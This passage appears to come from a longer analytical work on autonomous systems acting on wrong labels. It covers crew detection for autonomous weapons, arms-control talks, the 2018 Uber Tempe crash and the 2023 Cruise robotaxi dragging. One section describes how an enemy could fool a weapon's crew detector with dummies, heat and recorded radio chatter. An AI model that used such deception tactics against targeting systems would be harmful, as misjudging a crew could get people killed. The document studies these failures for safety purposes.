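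For most of the last century, the type of vehicle showed whether people were aboard. Tanks had crews and torpedoes didn't. Engineers have since built vehicles that can operate with or without a crew. In 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter with an optional-pilot system flew with nobody aboard, and the same aircraft can carry a crew. Correctly classifying it as a Black Hawk therefore doesn't establish whether anyone is inside.

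Older aircraft converted to fly without a pilot also make it hard to tell whether anyone is aboard. The US Air Force turns retired F-16 fighters into target drones that a pilot can still fly. In 2024 Ukraine attacked a site deep inside Russia with what appeared to be a light sports aircraft converted to fly without a pilot. A defence system that learned from this attack to treat such aircraft as drones would endanger amateur pilots who stray off course.

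People can also be aboard a vehicle that has no place for a crew. Ukrainian units have used small ground robots to carry wounded soldiers away from the front. A classifier may correctly label such a robot as an uncrewed type while it is carrying a casualty. A strike on an empty vehicle can still kill the mechanic refuelling it or the people unloading its supplies. A supply robot is most likely to be standing still, and so easy to hit, when somebody is working on it.

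### The enemy's reasons to disguise

All these mistakes can happen without anyone trying to cause them. An enemy who knows the rule has reasons to cause them deliberately.

If a weapon spares crewed vehicles, the easiest way to protect an uncrewed one is to make it look crewed. A dummy in the driver's seat, a heater and some recorded radio chatter might be enough. The law of war forbids soldiers to pose as civilians in order to attack, but it permits decoys and camouflage, so pretending that a military truck has a driver is probably lawful. The trick kills no one directly, because it only makes the weapon hold its fire, but that is a serious failure if the truck is a bomb. After a few such losses, commanders would be tempted to relax the rule and let the weapon attack vehicles that look crewed, which would put real crews at risk.

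Making a crewed vehicle look empty is more dangerous, and crews can do it unintentionally. They already hide their heat, close their hatches and stay off the radio to avoid being found, which also removes evidence that people are aboard. Some deception may be intentional. Canning worried that an enemy might trick a robot into killing when it shouldn't, because political support for such weapons could then vanish almost at once. He proposed recording the robot's sensor data, as police cars record traffic stops, to provide evidence of the enemy's guilt, though a recording can settle blame only after the strike.

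### What sensors can show about a crew

The best evidence that a target has no one aboard is that it physically couldn't. A two-kilogram quadcopter can't carry a person, and no pilot could stay conscious through the tightest turns that some missiles make. This rules out a crew for most missiles and small drones, but not for a truck, a speedboat or any aircraft big enough for a seat, which are the cases in doubt.

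When a machine could be either crewed or uncrewed, the system has to look for signs of a person. An ordinary camera may show a face through a windscreen at short range and in good light. An infrared camera can detect the body heat of someone in an open hatch, but window glass blocks most of that radiation, and armour hides a body completely. Radar can pick up the small movements of a breathing chest at close range, but not through a metal hull. Radio signals are ambiguous because crewed aircraft also have data links, and a drone that navigates by itself may not transmit anything. IFF, the coded query described in the previous section, is used to check which side an aircraft is on and doesn't detect whether anyone is aboard.

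Most of these signs can show that a vehicle is crewed but not that it is empty. A face in the window shows that someone is inside, but seeing no face behind ten centimetres of steel shows almost nothing. Apparent signs of people can also mislead, as in Popular Science's example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people.

Canning listed imaging radar, infrared and low-light cameras for finding weapons, and said that no single sensor would be enough. His briefing gives no error rate for finding weapons or detecting crews. Popular Science reported that in a sales demonstration in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company said his targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. One demonstration can't establish an error rate,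 but this one shows that an algorithm promoted for telling vehicles apart can fail to tell a person from a tree.

It is possible to work out how good a crew detector would have to be. Take the values from the first section: destroying an empty vehicle gains 1, destroying a crewed one costs 1,000, and the detector correctly reports "empty" for 95% of empty vehicles. Let s be the share of vehicles of this type that have someone aboard, and m the rate at which the detector misses a crew. Attacking every vehicle that it reports as empty is worthwhile only if

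s × m × 1,000 < (1 − s) × 0.95

The table gives the highest acceptable m for several values of s. The last column shows how many crewed vehicles a tester would have to present, with no misses, to be 95% confident that the detector meets that limit.

| Share of vehicles with people aboard | Highest acceptable miss rate | Crewed test vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4% | about 30 |
| 10% | 0.86% | about 350 |
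| 50% | 0.095% | about 3,150 |
| 90% | 0.011% | about 28,400 |

A mediocre detector is good enough where almost every vehicle is empty, but where half have crews, it must miss fewer than one crew in a thousand. The tests would also have to be independent, with different weather, distances and vehicles, so testing the detector 3,150 times on one parked truck would not be enough.

An enemy can change both the detector's miss rate and the share of vehicles that have people in them. A miss rate measured on crews who sat still for a test does not apply to crews who are hiding. An army that has been sending out empty trucks can also start putting drivers in them at any time, and retesting the detector would not reveal the change.

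### Target limits in law and policy

Governments and humanitarian organisations have proposed limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. Most of these proposals distinguish people from objects, or civilian objects from military ones, rather than crewed objects from uncrewed ones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for UN talks in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning those that target humans directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". An object can become a lawful target in several ways. A tank is one by its nature, but a farmer's lorry becomes one only through use, for instance when it carries ammunition, which a sensor may be unable to detect. The ICRC's restriction would prohibit autonomous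 weapons from targeting the lorry even then. They could still target the tank, with or without a crew, so in this respect the proposal is close to Canning's.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years on a text. Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects", which appears to be a looser standard than the ICRC's. The draft is firmer on predictability and prohibits using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the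 law requires.

That wording was provisional. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and two days later The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. Austria's delegate complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". The December limits on targets may therefore have been changed or removed. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record its view that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require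 constant direct control.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. They agreed that experts should develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions.

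The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a UN committee resolution from October in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The coalition warned that the delay puts civilians at risk. The convention still has no protocol that limits the targets of autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them.

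US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has more immediate effect, but it binds only American forces, and the department can rewrite it. It was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't forbid autonomous weapons that target people, but it normally requires senior officials to approve them before development and again before use. The 2023 version waives that review for certain supervised defensive weapons that engage only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than personnel. An attacking aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a pilot in it, since the exemption seems to fit systems like Aegis and Patriot.

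The directive covers deception in its 2012 definition of a failure, which includes spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) quotes this definition.

### Safeguards when the label is wrong

Supporters of autonomous weapons with limited targets can reply that nobody would rely on the classifier alone. Commanders would also restrict the weapon to military objects, keep a person supervising it, and confine it to a certain place and time. Some of these measures help much more than others once the system has mistaken a crewed vehicle for an empty one.

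Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature hardly helps. The Tornado and the jets that the Gettysburg fired on were military by nature, so the restriction would not have protected them. It protects civilians in a lorry when the system identifies the lorry correctly, but fails if the system mistakes the lorry for an armoured vehicle, because the system applies the restriction to its own classification. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, makes the same objection to weapons that target only machines, telling Popular Science that if bad data lead one of them to attack people, "you're back to square one".

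Human supervision helps when the supervisor knows something that the system doesn't. For example, a supervisor who has just heard on the radio that a ground robot is bringing back a casualty can stop the attack, but one who has only the same infrared picture as the classifier probably can't. Automation bias makes them even less likely to object. UNIDIR warns that more machine autonomy can leave the human struggling to understand what the system is doing, and concludes that pairing people with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm.

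Limits on place and time are more useful because they don't depend on the label. They reduce the number of people a wrong label could hurt. In the table, moving from an area where 10% of the vehicles have people aboard to one where 1% do raises the acceptable miss rate from 0.86% to 9.4%. A short mission also leaves less time for somebody to climb into a vehicle after the last check. But the commander has to be right about who is in the area, and that belief can also be wrong, as it was when observers on the Gettysburg wrongly thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

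Canning's preference for disabling vehicles works even when the system is wrong about whether a vehicle has a crew, provided it aims to disable every vehicle, including those it believes are empty. If a disabling shot kills people in one crewed vehicle out of ten, and each such case still counts as a loss of 1,000, the average loss per mistake falls to 100 and the acceptable miss rate in every row of the table rises tenfold. His loudspeaker warning also works despite such mistakes, provided the system warns every vehicle. Both methods suit slow targets on land or at sea. A missile defence has no time to give a warning, and there is no safe way to disable an aircraft in flight.

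The December draft also included a cap on the number of engagements, which limits how many mistakes can follow the first, though it doesn't prevent the first. The cap addresses Scharre's worry about the size of a failure. If a weapon must stop after two attacks and wait for a person to inspect the results, one false belief can lead it to destroy at most two vehicles, however confident the system is. The drawback is greatest in the situation for which armies most want automation, since a ship with twenty missiles coming at it cannot stop for an inspection after the second.

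## The Uber test car crash in Tempe, 2018

In the Tempe, Arizona, crash, a wrong label mattered a great deal because the driverless car's software used an object's label to predict where the object would go.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed her. The car was driving itself along a mapped route, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its findings appear in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and, with a closer focus on the software, in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

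### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and to the left of the car's lane. The lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later. This is what the software made of her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
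| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
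| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction.

The lane widths in the final report imply that Herzberg walked about 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. At a steady pace, she would have been 7 metres from the car's lane when the radar detected her, 4 metres away at the 3.9-second mark and 2 metres away at the 2.5-second mark. The software never predicted that she would cross the road, and it predicted a collision only once she was already in front of the car.

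The row at 1.5 seconds shows how this false belief affected the car's plans. The software treated the object as stationary and partly in the lane, so it planned to steer around it on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan took the car towards where she was heading. The manoeuvre was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

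### Why the software never predicted a crossing

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a goal, which depended on how the software had classified the object. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it normally assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. If it classified the object as "other", it assigned no goal and treated the object as stationary, and as an obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

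Whenever the software changed the object's class, it stopped using the object's history. It still had Herzberg's current position, but detecting movement takes at least two positions for the same object, so most of the new labels in the table come with the prediction "stationary". At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, a label had lasted for more than one reading, so the software had some history, but it covered only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds. In that time she would have moved roughly 50 and 16 centimetres, apparently too little to override the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

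Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would not necessarily have saved her. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The final report is not quite consistent about why it never classified Herzberg as one. In one place the report gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason, and in another it treats the classification and the missing goal as separate failures. The second account fits the rest of the design better. Part of the classification problem may be that she becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about two seconds before the impact.

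*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to show how hard it is to tell whether a wrong predicted path comes from the prediction software or from misclassifying the object. In Tempe both were involved. A steady, correct label would probably have led to a usable prediction, and a prediction method that kept the object's history when its label changed might have done so too.

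Uber's software erased an object's history when its class changed. Keeping that history looks like the safer fix, because an object's label can still change as it is tracked. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), researchers tracked road users with roadside lidar. The majority class over each track was correct for 47 of 48 tracks, but one track passed through several classes as the estimate of the object's size grew. The researchers suggest giving the classifier more memory, so that it favours the most likely class over the whole track.

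### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the person in the driver's seat could take over. The car did not alert her when the second began.

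If the danger remained after the delay, the software calculated whether braking up to its limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked; otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could cause the car to make an extreme manoeuvre. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, because together they relied entirely on the driver to intervene.

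The Volvo also had its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The simulated car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations it missed her because slowing down gave her time to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's stated upper limit for the pedestrian function was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. A British test centre then repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

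### If the car had braked for anything moving towards its path

Suppose that Uber's software had ignored the class and braked for any object moving towards the car's path. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for a full second, in which she had walked about 1.6 metres sideways. Allow a little more time for certainty and let the car react at 3.9 seconds. According to the NTSB, it was then about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. A car moving at speed v that has to stop within a distance d needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. At 20 metres per second, which is about 45 mph, that is

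20² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s²

This is firm braking but less than 40% of the software's limit. It would not have counted as an emergency, so the one-second delay would never have started.

The next table shows what happens if the car starts braking later and brakes as hard as both of Uber's limits allow. It then needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph.

| Braking starts (seconds before impact) | Distance left | Result |
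|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | Stops about 32 m short of her |
| 2.9 | 55 m | Stops about 13 m short |
| 2.5 | 47 m | Stops about 5 m short |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Reaches her at about 30 mph |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Reaches her at about 35 mph |

These figures apply if Herzberg keeps walking as she did, the lidar positions are accurate enough to show her moving, and the brakes respond at once. The road was dry, and police found in tests that the car could brake harder than the software's limit. The distances below the first row come from adding up the recorded speeds and could be wrong by a couple of metres. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the car would travel another 10 metres before slowing. It would still stop in time in the first two rows, but not in the third.

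The second row adds a one-second delay to the first, and the car still stops. The last row removes the delay, but the impact speed falls only from 39 to about 35 mph because the software had to build up the braking force slowly. The delay alone therefore explains little of the crash. Before it began, the software had already let more than two seconds pass in which ordinary braking would have been enough.

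The calculation leaves out the times such a rule would make the car brake for nothing, such as when a person walks up to a kerb and stops, or a car drifts towards a lane line and back. North Mill Avenue carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day, while a one-day count near the crash site found 66 pedestrians, so nearly everything the rule reacted to there would be a vehicle, usually one that would have stayed in its lane. Needless braking can also cause crashes. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The investigators don't say how many of those followed an unnecessary stop.

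The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. If failing to brake for a person counts as a harm of 1,000 and a needless gentle slowdown as 1, the first section's rule favors slowing down once the chance that somebody is about to cross passes 0.1%. For an emergency stop, which counts as 50 if needless, the threshold is about 4.8%. A car can therefore brake gently and early on weak evidence, then release the brakes if the object stops. Uber's software did nothing about an object until it predicted a conflict, and by then an emergency stop was the only kind of braking left.

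Other developers have since made some braking decisions independent of how the software classifies an object. By 2023, Cruise's robotaxi software assumed that unclassified "occupied space" in the car's way was a pedestrian, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). A later section covers methods for recognising that an object is unfamiliar.

### The safety driver

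Uber's design relied on the employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at that time.

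An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with over-reliance on automation, all of which the Board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

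In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this ranking inexplicable. In his view, a driver inevitably loses vigilance after dozens of uneventful trips, and the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind. The Board's own report supports much of this. The Board wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the failures become rarer, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. But watching television goes well beyond a lapse of attention, and she knew that Uber prohibited phone use. Either an attentive driver or software that kept its tracking history would probably have saved Herzberg, so calling the driver's failure the cause and the software's a contribution does not mean that the software mattered less.

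### Uber's safety management and what it changed

Uber at first put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

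Uber also had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

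The company knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a test track to train its drivers to expect such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. Its cars had already driven the crash route about 50,000 times. The missing goal in the software was therefore a careless error in the sense used earlier.

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family (Ryan, 2024, *What's my role?*).

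Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber also let the braking force build up four times as fast. In the calculation above, this faster build-up would cut the impact speed for braking at 1.2 seconds from about 35 mph to a little over 20.

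Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But its engineers had known the details of this crash for months, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but that result comes from low-speed driving, where stopping distances are short and the software doesn't have to predict as far ahead. It doesn't show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph on North Mill Avenue.

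## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

The Uber car in Tempe braked too late. Five years later in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Its software was designed to pull over after a minor collision and had misclassified this one as minor.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing Market Street. A human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left hit a woman in the crosswalk on the far side of the junction and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

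Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Both reports appear in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), with many software details blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the Carnegie Mellon researcher Koopman (2024), merges the two reports' timelines and criticises the car's design.

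### How the car lost track of her

The times in this table count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | The pedestrian | The software |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Enters the crosswalk against the signal | Tracks her, and soon predicts that she will cross its lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | Leaves the robotaxi's lane | Tracks her |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Does not predict that she will enter its lane |
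| −2.0 | 17.6 | Is on the Nissan | Drops her track, then recognises her on and off |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | Lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Lies in its path | Brakes and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her | Infers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | Is under the car | Has stopped |
| 1.83 | Moving again | Is under the car | Starts to pull over |
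| 5.8 | 7.7 or less | Is under the car | Registers a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Is under the rear of the car | Has stopped for good |

The software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the robotaxi hit her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's, and the two were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's, and didn't account for what would happen if she and the Nissan collided.

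Once she was tumbling over the Nissan, the software could recognise her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. It braked because of the rule mentioned in the previous section, under which it treated unidentified "occupied space" ahead as a possible person.

According to Exponent's figures, the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent nonetheless concludes that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is better supported for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Braking at every sign of trouble also causes harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, citing TechCrunch, reports dozens of injuries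 to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in one year. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

### Why it moved again

A separate part of Cruise's software detected collisions and chose the car's response. It ranked a collision's severity partly by the kind of object involved and by which side of the car the object had hit. It responded to more severe collisions with an emergency stop and to less severe ones with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over to the edge of the road.

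The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. To decide which side of the car had been hit, it looked up her track from just before the impact. By then she was so low and so close to the bumper that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car and the software inferred a side impact. The software had classified her only intermittently, but that made no difference here because this part of it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person.

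The robotaxi also had a false belief about its lane. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that it still had to move over. Exponent calls the inferred side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. From its description, correcting either belief would probably have kept the car where it was.

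The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

Her body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel slip. That wheel's rotation came to differ so much from the others' that the software detected a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car could have kept driving toward a place to stop for up to 30 metres. The software does not appear to have ever detected that a person was underneath. Exponent found no failed sensor or software fault that could have contributed.

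### What the manoeuvre took for granted

The robotaxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk does not have to be minimal.

Pulling over is sensible after a scooter has scraped the door, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can be hit from behind and may block an ambulance. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it, and the software has to be right about that as well as about where the road ends. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the assumption that nobody is there is more likely to be wrong than the one about the road.

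If the harms are weighted as in the Tempe example, the car should move off only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.1%. On a fast road, where a needless stop is more dangerous, the threshold is about 4.8%. This car had just hit something it was treating as a person, and its sensors had not detected that person getting clear.

Waiting would also have given a human the chance to decide. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one staff member saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote staff's permission to move. Uber's car needed the distance it lost by waiting one second before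 braking, but a ten-second wait before a stationary car moves off usually delays the trip only slightly. Ten seconds would probably have been enough here.

### Remembering people who drop out of view

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* describes the car as essentially forgetting the pedestrian twice, first when it lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and again when it began to pull over just after running over a presumed pedestrian. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

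Trackers delete objects after repeated missed detections for a good reason, since many of those objects were never there. But a missed detection is evidence of absence only if the sensor could have detected the person. Let p be the probability that somebody is in a certain place, and d the chance that the sensors would detect a person there. After a scan that finds nobody, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

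If there is a 50% chance that a person is in a particular place, and the sensors have a clear view and would detect a person there 99% of the time, one empty scan lowers the probability to about 1%. If the place is under the car, where the sensors can't detect anyone, the probability stays at 50% however many scans come back empty. A tracker that only counts empty scans will delete the person in both cases.

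A better tracker would delete a person's track only after detecting them somewhere else, or after clearly viewing every place they could have reached. Those places are few in the first second or two after losing sight of someone, because a person on foot covers about 1.5 metres per second. If the sensors have covered all of them except the space under the car, the person is probably there.

This rule would soon make driving impossible if the car applied it to everyone. A pedestrian who walked behind a parked van a minute ago could be almost anywhere, including behind the robotaxi's rear bumper. It would be more practical to apply the rule only to people the car may have hit or last detected within a metre or two. The car can also use other evidence. The Cruise robotaxi had a camera view of the woman's legs, a record of the jolt as its front wheel went over her, and a wheel that slipped on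 a dry, level street for no other apparent reason.

People and animals can also end up under a car that hasn't hit them. In October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping to pick up passengers. A check that runs only after a collision cannot prevent this kind of death.

### What the recall repaired

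Cruise recalled the software in its 950 driverless cars in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect narrowly: after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path, the car may pull over when it should stay still. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions, and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

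How much the update fixed depends on details the company did not publish. It may have made the car stay put after any collision that could involve a person, wherever the impact was, which would protect people even when the software is wrong about where they are. Or it may only have made the software better at recognising a frontal impact with someone lying down. A different mistake about position could then still trigger the same manoeuvre. The recall report mentions no change to the tracking that lost the pedestrian, to the map, or to the role of the remote staff. If a child crawled under a parked robotaxi, the updated software would have no collision to detect.

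The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix could improve the cars' ability to detect pedestrians, including those under the car. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so the crash is consistent with the estimate, though it makes the figure of one per 100 million miles look optimistic. Crashes that are rare per mile also happen more often as fleets grow. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according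 to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. If the average ride is five miles, a fleet of that size with Cruise's defect would have such a crash every four to 40 weeks.

The update was not on the road for long. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its software was still in use on public roads.

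Cruise's handling of the crash also delayed outside scrutiny of the dragging. Before a meeting on 3 October, NHTSA had asked whether the car or the remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped underneath. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then. The meeting had a poor connection. A Cruise employee paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead. It found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Cruise did not interview its remote staff, who had watched part of the incident, until 10 October.

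### When staying put is dangerous

Having a robotaxi stop and wait for help whenever something goes wrong would be simpler, but a stationary car is safe only if other drivers notice it in time. That is reasonable to expect on a 25 mph street and much less so on a ring road. In Wuhan in the spring of 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries.

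In San Diego, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on a railway crossing as the barriers came down. Mondo reports, citing a security guard's account to local television, that the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking its rear window. Nobody was hurt. Leaving the tracks was probably right, but reversing was safe only if neither passenger had walked behind the car. Waymo declined to answer questions, so it is not known whether the software was still tracking the passengers.

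## Stopped school buses and people hidden from view

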